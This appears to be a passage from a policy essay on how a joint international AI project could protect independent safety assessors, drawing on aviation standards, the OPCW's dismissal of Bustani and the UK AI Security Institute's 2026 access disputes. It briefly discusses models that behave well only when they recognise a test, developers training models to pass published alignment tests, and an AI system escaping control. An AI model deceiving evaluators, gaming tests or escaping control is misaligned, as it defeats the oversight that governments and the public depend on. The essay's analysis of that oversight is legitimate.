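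Jeffrey discussed the statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule for cases in which nobody can justify a probability for each hypothesis. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both A and B would wait under this rule, since the worst result of waiting is a lost gain of 1 or 4 and the worst result of proceeding is a loss of 99. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic for general use, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to harm people. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

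The minimax rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, may suit a model that can recognise a test. If the model behaves well only to gain access, the assessors face an opponent, and the evidence will look best when they are most wrong. But the rule cannot help if a rival might cause the same catastrophe while the project waits, because the worst outcome is then the same whether or not the project goes ahead.

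When a harm is possible but the science is unsettled, EU food law lets the authorities decide whether to take provisional protective measures. Any measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, under which unresolved uncertainty stops the project, fits irreversible harm better, though it will sometimes stop a safe model. Whichever rule the states prefer, they should adopt it before they receive the verdict, and the assessors should report the spread of their estimates and the reasons for it.

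### The democratic objection to an expert veto

If a negative verdict binds the council, the assessors may seem to be governing. In the example, a binding order to stop would impose A's values on B. B's government could fairly tell its voters that unelected scientists had decided what their security was worth. People can reasonably disagree about whether to accept a small chance of disaster in return for new medicines or protection from an enemy, and an expert in machine learning has no special authority on that question. Inductive risk strengthens the complaint, since the assessors' own fears may have influenced their estimate.

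States can answer much of this objection by binding themselves to a risk limit in advance. If the council has voted for a limit of 1 per cent and the assessors report a risk of 2 per cent, the project stops under the council's own rule. Voters keep control as long as their governments can change the limit openly. Voters also need an honest estimate, because they cannot hold a minister responsible for accepting a risk that the minister has hidden.

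The council's democratic claim is also limited. In an override, six governments would be accepting a risk on behalf of people in more than 180 other countries, who did not elect them. The assessors have no mandate from those people either, but an override would hardly represent the will of everyone at risk.

Self-binding is less convincing when *p* is deeply uncertain. A limit of 3.9 per cent does not settle whether to stop when the median estimate of *p* is 2 per cent and the mean is 5.5 per cent, and assessors who decide that themselves are making a political choice. A veto is therefore easier to justify when a measured failure rate exceeds an agreed limit than when the verdict rests on five people's judgment. The states could still choose in advance to stop whenever the assessors cannot agree, but they would need a way to revisit that choice. Otherwise, a few assessors whom no evidence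 could satisfy might halt the project permanently.

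## Standards agreed before the case arises: civil aviation

A government that dislikes a negative verdict will find it harder to call the test unfair if it helped write the test and accepted it before anyone knew which model would fail.

Governments also have better reasons to want a strict test before a case arises. Suppose six members expect a series of models, each especially useful to one of them. Compared with a strict test, a lenient one gives the member that wants the current model a gain of 4 and each of the others a loss of 1, because they share the danger and benefit little. Once everyone knows which member wants the model, that member will argue for leniency. Before then, if each member has a one in six chance of being the one favoured, the lenient test has an expected value of 4 × 1/6 − 1 × 5/6 = −1/6 for each of them, so all six can agree on the strict test.

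With these invented numbers, the method fails when a member expects to be the favoured one more than a fifth of the time, because it then prefers the lenient test from the start. A government that hosts the computers and leads in AI might expect to want nearly every model first.

States have agreed on technical rules for civil aviation in advance since the 1940s. Nearly every country sends aircraft abroad and receives foreign ones, so a government that wants lax rules for its own airlines has to accept them for foreign airlines too.

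### How states make an aviation standard

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Article 37 requires the organisation to adopt international standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years.

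Work on a standard often begins with an accident, because investigators' recommendations are one source of proposals. Groups of specialists from governments and industry study the problem, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, reviews their recommendations and sends them to states and industry for comment. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes how the Commission then revises the text and adds an assessment of its likely impact before passing it to the Council.

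Governments nominate the members of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, and the ICAO Council appoints them. Members must have experience in the science and practice of aeronautics, and they serve as experts rather than as government delegates. However, their independence has a weak legal basis. The convention's rule against ICAO officials taking instructions from governments doesn't mention the Commission, and each government pays its own nominees.

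The Council is the political body. It gained four seats this year, which ICAO's members filled on 20 November, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reported. Adopting a standard takes two thirds of the Council, now 27 of 40 votes. Under Article 90, the standard then goes to all member states and takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of them, now 97, register disapproval. Governments that don't respond are not counted as disapproving.

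Governments do not judge any particular airline or aircraft during this process. Article 41 exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if the manufacturer submits the prototype to the national authorities for certification less than three years after the standard's adoption. A government can therefore vote for a stricter rule without subjecting an aircraft that its own manufacturers have nearly finished to that rule.

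A joint AI project could follow the same sequence before training begins. A panel would propose the number of trials, the definition of a breach and the pass mark, and the governments would comment and vote. In the opening example, the governments would already have decided whether a clean trial counts if the model wrote that the setting was probably a test. A government could still call that rule mistaken after the verdict, but would have to explain why it had accepted the rule.

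### Departures that everyone can see

Article 38 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* lets a state depart from an ICAO standard without anyone's approval if it finds the standard impracticable or considers different rules necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within sixty days if the Council has just amended the standard. The Council must then tell every other state.

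Like an override, a notified departure is open, so other governments can protect themselves. They have to recognise the departing country's airworthiness certificates only if its requirements meet the minimum international standards. If an aircraft fell short of an international standard when it was certified, its certificate must come with a full list of the shortfalls, and the aircraft may not enter another country without that country's permission. Departing from a standard therefore has fairly few consequences for a government at home, but its airlines may lose access to other countries.

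The arrangement depends on states reporting their differences honestly and completely, and their record is mixed. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, a little over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences. Four in five have difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national handbook that pilots and airlines use. ICAO mostly blames a shortage of qualified staff, complicated standards and poor coordination within governments, rather than deceit.

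These figures measure reporting systems, so they don't show how many departures go unreported. They do mean that a state that has notified nothing may comply fully or may never have compared its rules with the standard. A joint AI project would have far fewer standards and could require each member to declare whether it complies with each one. Assessors could then check the declarations, and a false declaration would be easier to prove than an omission.

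### Audits and red flags

ICAO began auditing states' safety oversight in 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors examine the national regulator rather than individual airlines. They work from a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 states, and the average score was 69 per cent. States scored 78 per cent on having adequate aviation laws but only 57 per cent on resolving the safety problems they had identified.

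States can also ask to postpone an audit. ICAO postponed ten activities at states' request in the three years to the end of 2024. For 2025 alone, ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists seven postponements against 20 activities. ICAO's Assembly has urged states to accept the planned dates unless they have compelling reasons not to, but a reluctant government could easily use that exception to delay an audit.

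The most serious finding is a *Significant Safety Concern*. ICAO uses the term when a state lets an airline or other operator keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. If the state does not resolve the concern in time, ICAO puts a red flag beside the state's name on a public website.

Thailand received a red flag from ICAO on 18 June 2015. Its regulator had missed a deadline and 33 issues remained unresolved, according to The Nation Thailand's *ICAO's lifting of red flag a significant turning point for Thailand* (2017). FlightGlobal reported that the flag sharply curtailed expansion plans in north Asia for newer long-haul carriers such as Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration also downgraded Thailand, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United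 States.

Thailand's government replaced its aviation regulator in October 2015. British experts arrived the following April to help the new regulator recertify the country's airlines, according to AviationPros. ICAO's auditors returned in September 2017 to check the work, and ICAO lifted its red flag on 6 October, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *Thailand red flag lifted*. The government had strong commercial reasons to want the finding removed, but it had to wait more than two years, until it could show the auditors new evidence.

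ICAO itself did not ban any flights. During a later case, Airways Magazine quoted its spokesman, Anthony Philbin, as saying that red flags are not a punishment or a threat. They inform other countries, and each decides how to respond. The finding hurt Thailand because other governments could withhold permission for flights.

### A state with a strategic motive

Thailand wanted to regain access to foreign markets, but Russia in 2022 had reasons to accept losing it. After invading Ukraine, Russia let its airlines put aircraft leased from foreign owners on the Russian register. HSToday reports that close to 500 are thought to have moved. Many were still registered elsewhere, although Article 18 of the convention prohibits valid registration in two states. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes international condemnation of Russia for violation of aviation rules* (2022) called the Russian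 government's safety violations a deliberate attempt to get round EU sanctions.

On 28 March, ICAO asked Russia how it made sure that aircraft had left their previous registers. Russia did not supply the evidence, so the audit programme identified an immediate safety risk. The committee that validates such concerns considered the case on 26 May. ICAO notified member states of the finding on 15 June, before the political Council issued its own statement on 28 June (ICAO, 2022).

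Russia could not prevent a finding by withholding evidence, because the missing evidence counted against Russia. A joint AI project should likewise count a member's refusal to hand over a model's logs against that member.

The finding did not make Russia comply. The Insider reported that ICAO had warned Russia it would receive a public red flag if it had not corrected the problem by mid-September, and Russia received the flag. Three years later, Russia raised the concern again in a working paper that ICAO (2025) circulated. Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, so Russia had less access to lose.

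The case also moved slowly. Member states were notified eleven weeks after the request for evidence, and the public flag was not due until nearly six months after that request. The aircraft kept flying in the meantime. In the opening example, one government could connect the model to the research computers long before a process this slow finished, unless the model had to stay disconnected until the assessors reported.

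### What aviation has and an AI project lacks

Aviation standards are based on a large record of ordinary flights and a smaller one of accidents. Fatal crashes fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, according to ICAO figures in The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. The 2025 rate was 0.11 per million departures, which implies about 36 million departures that year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an AI model fails on no more than 0.11 tasks per million, assessors would need about 27 million independent trials without a failure.

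Nobody can say exactly how much the audits have helped. ICAO finds far fewer fatal accidents than projected from the lowest accident rate before 1999, but acknowledges that technology and other safety measures improved over the same years. Scores on repeat audits rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and stayed level or fell in 39, by an average of 15. These results are modest evidence that audits improve oversight and weaker evidence that they prevent crashes.

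The record also depends on states' willingness to publish accident reports. Fewer than half of states have effective procedures for completing and publishing these reports within a year, and some national authorities have chosen to withhold particular ones. The pilots' federation IFALPA and other aviation bodies complain that missing reports deprive the industry of safety lessons. An AI project would have fewer incidents to learn from, and its members would have stronger security reasons to hide them.

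Alignment tests would also go out of date faster. ICAO typically needs two years to set a standard. In that time, the computing required for a given AI capability would fall about ninefold, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cited. An exemption like the one for nearly finished aircraft could cover the model that exposed a gap in the tests. Assessors would need to be able to add a test as soon as they discovered a new danger. Adding tests this way would weaken the protection that comes from agreeing on standards in advance, and a member could fairly complain that the rules had changed against it. The council could answer the complaint by reviewing the new test in a recorded vote, provided the model stayed on hold until then.

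A test that everyone knows in advance is easier to game. ICAO found that national regulators often write their guidance for air navigation inspectors to mirror the audit questions, instead of setting out what the inspectors should verify. Developers could train a model on the published alignment test until it passed without becoming any safer. The governments should therefore agree on the method, the definitions and the pass mark, while the assessors keep the tasks secret.

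Article 38 transfers least well to AI. A badly inspected airliner endangers the people on board and on the ground, and other countries can refuse to let it in. An AI system that escaped control on one member's computers could spread to machines anywhere. Other members would learn of the danger from a notice that the member had departed from the standard, but they would have no way to keep the system out. The threat of being refused chips or future models might deter a member beforehand, but refusing them would not contain a system that had already escaped.

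The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* is stricter over the high seas, where no state controls the airspace and Article 12 applies the international rules of the air in place of national ones. This is a better model for any step that could let an AI system escape, since the danger would not stop at the border of the state that took the step. Members could keep the right to notify differences on matters that affect only their own territory, such as how they license their staff.

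Two of the convention's exemptions would undo this protection if a joint project copied them. The convention does not apply to military aircraft, and it does not restrict states affected by a war or a declared national emergency. The military exemption would probably cover the project's most capable models, and a government that feared losing a race could declare an emergency as soon as the verdict arrived.

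## Appointing and removing the people who make the finding

Even when every government has accepted a test, people still have to run it. A government that can't change the test may try to replace those people, or let them know that it could.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government. Member states promise not to try to influence them. Officials who work under such rules are called *international civil servants*. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the same two rules, which cover the Director-General, inspectors and other staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and make no more.

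A government barred from telling an official what to find may still have a vote on whether the official keeps the job. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the OPCW's first Director-General.

### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's members appointed Bustani for four years in 1997. In May 2000, a year before that term ended, they reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. US Secretary of State Colin Powell called the organisation's accomplishments "very impressive" in February 2001, according to a letter from Bustani in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002).

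According to Bustani, American officials asked Brazil in January 2002 to recall him, as if he worked for its government, and Brazil declined. On 28 February they asked him directly to resign. When he refused, they threatened to withhold the US contribution, which was 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget.

In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, a political body of 41 member states. Seventeen voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two thirds of all Council members. The United States then gathered enough support to call a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. On 22 April 2002 the Conference ended Bustani's appointment with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Most European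 governments voted for removal, although France abstained. Brazil, Russia and China were among the seven that voted against.

In the Council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion, but the Conference required a two-thirds majority only of members "present and voting", which excluded abstainers. Bustani had warned foreign ministers of this three weeks earlier. With the same 48 votes, the motion would have failed under either of the other rules below.

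| Two thirds of | Votes needed | Result with 48 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Members voting for or against (the actual rule) | 37 of 55 | Removed |
| Members voting or abstaining | 66 of 98 | Stays |
| All OPCW members | 97 of 145 | Stays |

Some governments might have voted differently under another rule, but Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the abstainers had voted against the motion. Under the same rule, two governments in a six-member joint AI project could remove the chief assessor even if a third voted against it, provided the other three abstained.

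### The charges and the Iraq question

The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, accused Bustani of poor financial management, contempt for the Council and damage to staff morale. He argued that no international organisation can thrive unless its members support its management. He declined to give details of particular instances, according to Acronym's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. The only ground given in the Conference's decision was "lack of confidence", the phrase in the American draft that the OPCW had circulated as *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002).

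Bustani replied that auditors had found no mismanagement, and that Americans nominated by Washington had always run the organisation's finances. He blamed the shortage of money on inadequate budgets and unpaid dues, including €1.6 million that the United States owed. He also offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States refused.

Outside observers disagreed about how well he had run the OPCW. Douglas Scott, of the Canadian disarmament organisation the Markland Group, found no legal grounds for dismissal in some thirty American complaints. He attributed about a quarter of them to an inadequate budget, for which he largely blamed the United States. Trevor Findlay, who directed the London verification centre VERTIC, also criticised the American campaign but said the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired". Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive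 Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reported both assessments.

Bustani believed that his approaches to Iraq had provoked the campaign. He had encouraged Iraq to join the convention and suggested to members of the UN Security Council that OPCW inspections might end the deadlock over Iraq's weapons. Membership would have opened Iraq to those inspections while Washington was considering war.

The documents confirm that Bustani sought Iraq's membership, and he listed this among the initiatives for which American officials had criticised him. They don't establish that he was removed because of it. When a reporter asked about Iraq, the State Department's spokesman said only that the question was how the organisation operated. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that an unnamed colleague called Bustani's theory silly. Disputes over money and over inspections of American chemical plants could also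 explain the campaign against him.

Mahley also said that Bustani, hoping to avoid the special session, had privately offered on 5 April to let the United States choose an American as his next deputy. Mahley presented this as proof that Bustani's talk of independence was insincere. If Mahley quoted the offer accurately, it also suggests how much an official may concede under threat of dismissal. According to Bustani, an OPCW inspection plan needed four signatures to be valid, including the deputy's. A deputy loyal to Washington could therefore have held up any inspection.

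A joint AI project could use several signatures more safely by requiring every signatory to agree before a model is called safe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, which any station can put on hold by calling "no-go". A government with a loyal official in one post could then delay a safe model but could not get a dangerous one approved.

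### Judgment 2232

Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for the OPCW and other international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. Its staff rules let staff members appeal but also placed them under the Director-General's authority, so in the OPCW's view the Director-General could not be a staff member. It also argued that the Conference's decision was political, not administrative. Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead, but these would generally have needed the OPCW's cooperation.

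The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003 rejected these objections. It held that the Director-General was an international civil servant because the convention's ban on taking instructions applied to him as well as to other staff. Ending one person's appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the organisation's highest body had taken it for political reasons.

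The OPCW also objected that Bustani had skipped its internal appeals council. The tribunal replied that this procedure made no sense for him, because he would have been appealing to a council set up under his own former authority, and his successor would have made the final decision.

The tribunal accepted that the United States had properly convened the special session and that the Conference had broad powers over the organisation. But it found that the Conference had "felt bound" to dismiss Bustani at the insistent request of the United States and had given extremely vague reasons. The OPCW argued that lack of confidence was itself an exceptional circumstance justifying dismissal.

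The judges saw the independence of international civil servants as an essential guarantee for the organisations as well as for the officials. A fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation from pressure only if the states that made the appointment can't end it whenever they like. The tribunal left open dismissal for grave misconduct, provided that the accused could first make a defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been able to do.

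The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded him the pay he would have received until May 2005, less anything the OPCW had already paid him for leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme of technical assistance for developing countries.

### Why he won but did not return

Bustani did not ask for his job back. Six days after he filed his complaint, the Conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter to succeed him, for a term lasting until July 2006. The judgment came almost fifteen months after the dismissal. It compensated Bustani for the lost years but did not put him back in charge of the OPCW.

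Removing Bustani also cost little compared with the funding some members feared losing. Three ambassadors told the Conference before the vote that it would cost about €217,000. The American contribution that year was €12 million, half of it still unpaid, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). The tribunal later ordered the organisation to pay the compensation, so all members shared the cost, not just the governments that had voted for removal.

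The casenote *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* raises the legal difficulty that the head of an international organisation is an employee but also has a constitutional role in it. The tribunal mostly treated Bustani as an employee, and in doing so reviewed a decision by the OPCW's highest political body. Governments might reasonably object that they had accepted a staff tribunal to settle disputes about contracts and pay, not to judge whom they trusted to run a disarmament agency.

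The tribunal answered that Bustani would otherwise have had no court to go to. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* defends the ruling as a step towards greater autonomy for international organisations. Both views have some merit, but treating the case as an employment dispute probably limited what the judgment could achieve. A breach of contract usually leads to compensation, whereas protecting the office would have required someone with the power to keep Bustani in it while the case continued.

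The Chemical Weapons Convention had no provision for removing the Director-General. Before the vote, the OPCW's Legal Adviser had concluded that members could not end a Director-General's term early (*Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion*, 2002). The Conference relied instead on its general power to consider any matter within the convention's scope. A treaty for a joint AI project should therefore state who can remove the assessors and for what reasons. Otherwise, the council may claim the power to remove them when it wants to use it.

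### When a term runs out

The Legal Adviser pointed out that the OPCW's members could have declined to renew Bustani's appointment in 2000. A government that waits for an official's term to end usually doesn't have to prove misconduct or even give a reason.

Robert Watson, the American chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), lost his bid for re-election three days before the vote on Bustani. Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, describes him as a leading critic of the United States who called for urgent action on global warming. A year earlier, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The US government backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who won by 76 votes to 49. Pachauri also had wide support among developing countries, so the result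 doesn't show that American pressure alone removed Watson. Even so, a chair who hoped to be re-elected had much the same reason to fear displeasing the United States.

The United States tried and failed to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In March 2003 he had told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Washington argued that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms, but no rival candidate came forward for other governments to unite behind, as one had against Watson, and few joined the effort. The United States dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the IAEA's board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus.

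The US–China agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave its Director-General exposed to both recall and refusal of a second term. The Director-General would head the technical body for four years, renewable once, and the two-state council could recall them without showing cause. Council decisions require consensus, so both governments would have to agree to a recall. This would protect the Director-General better than Bustani was protected against a campaign led by one state, though the two governments could still agree to remove someone who had inconvenienced them both. But appointments also require consensus, so either government could refuse a second term on its own. A Director-General near the end of a first term would know this when deciding whether to order a pause in either government's training run.

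### The next job

An official limited to a single term can't seek reappointment but may still want another post. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, is running for UN Secretary-General while still leading the agency. A candidate needs nine votes in the Security Council and no vote against from any of its five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five have strong interests in matters the IAEA reports on, including Iran's nuclear programme.

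Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación* (2026) reported that Grossi received seven votes for and eight against in the Council's tenth informal poll, at the end of November. Three permanent members opposed him, as many as in the previous poll, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). Nobody had won, and at least one permanent member still opposed each candidate, according to the results in enikos.gr's *Η Ρεμπέκα Γκρίνσπαν επικράτησε στη 10η άτυπη ψηφοφορία* (2026).

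These polls show why such a candidacy creates a conflict of interest, though they provide no evidence that Grossi has changed a finding to win support. Someone who needs the consent of all five powers has a reason to avoid offending any of them. This might encourage vague conclusions more than favouritism towards one side. Other governments may also doubt an honest finding because they know what its author hopes to gain.

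Less senior assessors would have similar worries. Bustani's government supported him throughout, and he returned to Brazil's foreign service, but an assessor on loan from a government that wanted the model approved could expect worse treatment on returning home. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the person who challenges a decision in an AI organisation should not depend on its approval for pay or promotion. A joint project could extend this protection beyond the assessor's term by paying former assessors for two or three years while barring them from jobs with member governments and the companies that build the models. But much of the relevant expertise is in those companies, so a long ban might deter the people the project most needs.

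### Rules for tenure and removal

Members of the European Central Bank's executive board have two safeguards that Bustani lacked. They serve a single eight-year term, so a government can't reward them with another. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The request has to come from the bank's own governing bodies, so a government can't begin proceedings by itself.

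The same arrangement would make assessors harder to threaten, but it would also keep some poor ones in office. An expert in today's AI models might also understand little about those built near the end of an eight-year term. The council could reduce this problem by hiring temporary specialists who would advise the assessors but would not vote on the verdict.

How well a rule allowing removal only for cause protects assessors depends on what counts as a cause. Scott's suggested causes were corruption, exceeding legal powers and disregarding directions from the OPCW's political bodies. The first two would suit a joint AI project, but the third could defeat the rule's purpose, because a council might direct the assessors to use an easier test and then dismiss them for refusing. The treaty would have to exclude directions about methods, evidence and conclusions. Gross mismanagement could also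 be a cause if independent auditors established it, rather than the governments that disliked the verdict.

Dismissing an assessor should also take at least as many votes as overriding a finding. Suppose an override takes five of six governments and a dismissal takes four. Four governments that want the model couldn't override a finding against it, but they could replace the chief assessor and wait for a more favorable report. The threshold should count all members, not just those voting, so that a government can't make a dismissal easier by abstaining.

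If a court must approve a dismissal before it takes effect, the assessor stays in office by default. But the ILO tribunal took almost a year to decide Bustani's case, which is too long to leave a corrupt or incompetent assessor in charge of a dangerous model. The project could suspend the assessor on full pay and give the court sixty days to rule. The model would stay disconnected from the research computers in the meantime, so governments in a hurry would gain little by dismissing someone in the middle of an assessment.

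Staggering panel members' terms would give governments less to gain from each appointment. UN members elect five of the International Court of Justice's fifteen judges every three years, so no single election can replace a majority. Suppose a joint AI project had nine assessors serving single nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year and six votes needed to approve a model. If all nine would refuse a dangerous model, governments that controlled every appointment would need six years to get it approved. If five assessors already leaned towards approval, those governments might need only one well-timed vacancy.

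Governments can also exploit a vacancy by leaving it open, as the United States has done by blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Letting assessors stay until their successors arrive would keep the panel working, but member states that liked the current assessors could then block their replacement for years. The treaty could instead set a deadline for each appointment and, if the council missed it, let the remaining assessors fill the seat from a list of qualified candidates.

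## Money, staff and access to the systems being judged

Assessors with secure jobs still need a model to test, computers to test it on and colleagues to do the work. A government that controls any of these can weaken a verdict without dismissing anyone or editing the report.

Suppose the model in the opening example breaks its limits once in every 500 tasks. A thousand independent trials would give the assessors an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach. If a budget cut left them enough computing time for only a hundred trials, that chance would fall to 18 per cent. They would then probably see no breach, and could report that result accurately without anyone having hidden anything.

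Cutting the tests from a thousand trials to a hundred helps a government that wants to proceed if the project goes ahead unless the assessors find a breach. The cut works against that government if the project must first show that the model is safe, because a hundred clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 in 100, about ten times the upper limit after a thousand clean trials.

### The UK AI Security Institute in 2026

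The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. It relies on companies' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Only legislation could change this. In reply to a July 2025 parliamentary question about statutory powers for the Institute, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, argued for regulating most AI systems where people use them and did not commit to granting the powers.

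For a while, the Institute could rely on goodwill. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and within a week the Institute published a warning about what the model could do. The Washington think tank CEPA quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the Institute, as calling its partnership with the US government "very robust".

In June, the US government took more control over who could see new models. An executive order provided for developers to voluntarily give the government a preview before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government also temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as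 the first such request before a launch.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to approved American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the company had left the Institute out of its pre-release testing. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

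On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). If so, either US agencies finished reviewing Astra before the British testers received it, or the government did not apply the policy consistently.

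The British government didn't publicly criticise the request. It said that it was still working closely with Washington and the companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit.

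Much of this account depends on unnamed officials.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release | The director's letter to Parliament |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because Washington asked | Some British officials suspected it; nobody has confirmed it |
| Washington asked both companies to hold back new models | A senior US official and another source, both unnamed; a British official confirmed it |
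| Washington withdrew the request | A newspaper report, consistent with the minister's announcement |
| The Institute regained access to the latest models | The minister, who named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, but that is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the actual gap may have been longer. Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks when Narayan spoke, and his announcement didn't make clear whether the Institute had received it yet. The arrival of Gemini 4 Argon doesn't show that the gap had ended, because Google wasn't one of the two companies named in the reported request.

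There is no evidence that Washington wanted to prevent a negative verdict. Its stated reason is plausible, since a model that finds weaknesses in software could expose American networks before anyone had fixed those weaknesses. But whatever the motive, the request left the Institute unable to say anything from its own tests about Mythos 5.1, which customers were already using.

The episode also gives the Institute a reason to be careful about what it publishes. De Zoete credited its access to "trusted relationships", which a harsh report could damage. The Institute had recently published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, so it was evidently willing to embarrass Anthropic. There is no evidence that it lost access to the next version because of that account, but a tester in its position can't rule that out.

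When Narayan was asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In late October his government promised the Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can pay for more tests, but it doesn't give the Institute a right to access any model. In early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

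### What the Institute may look for

Until February 2025 the Institute was called the AI *Safety* Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name in a speech in Munich. Ten days later, in a letter explaining the change to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that the Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a team on criminal misuse.

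Alignment remained part of the Institute's work after the change. Kyle wrote in his letter that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But a minister had redirected the Institute without a vote in Parliament, and a later one could drop research on loss of control in the same way. The founding treaty of a joint AI project should therefore list the risks the assessors must examine, and let them add others without asking the council.

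Secrecy about testing makes a loss of access harder to notice. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the Institute their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Secrecy may encourage companies to cooperate, but outsiders may not learn that a company has refused access unless someone leaks it. Assessors in a joint project could avoid this by giving every member state a dated log of what they requested and what they received.

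### A right of access, and a penalty for refusing it

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. A joint project could write mandatory testing into its founding treaty. To be useful, the testers' right of access would have to cover the exact version that the project intends to use, a version without its safeguards, the training logs and records of past incidents. The treaty should also guarantee a minimum period for testing, so that a government could not hand over everything the evening before the vote.

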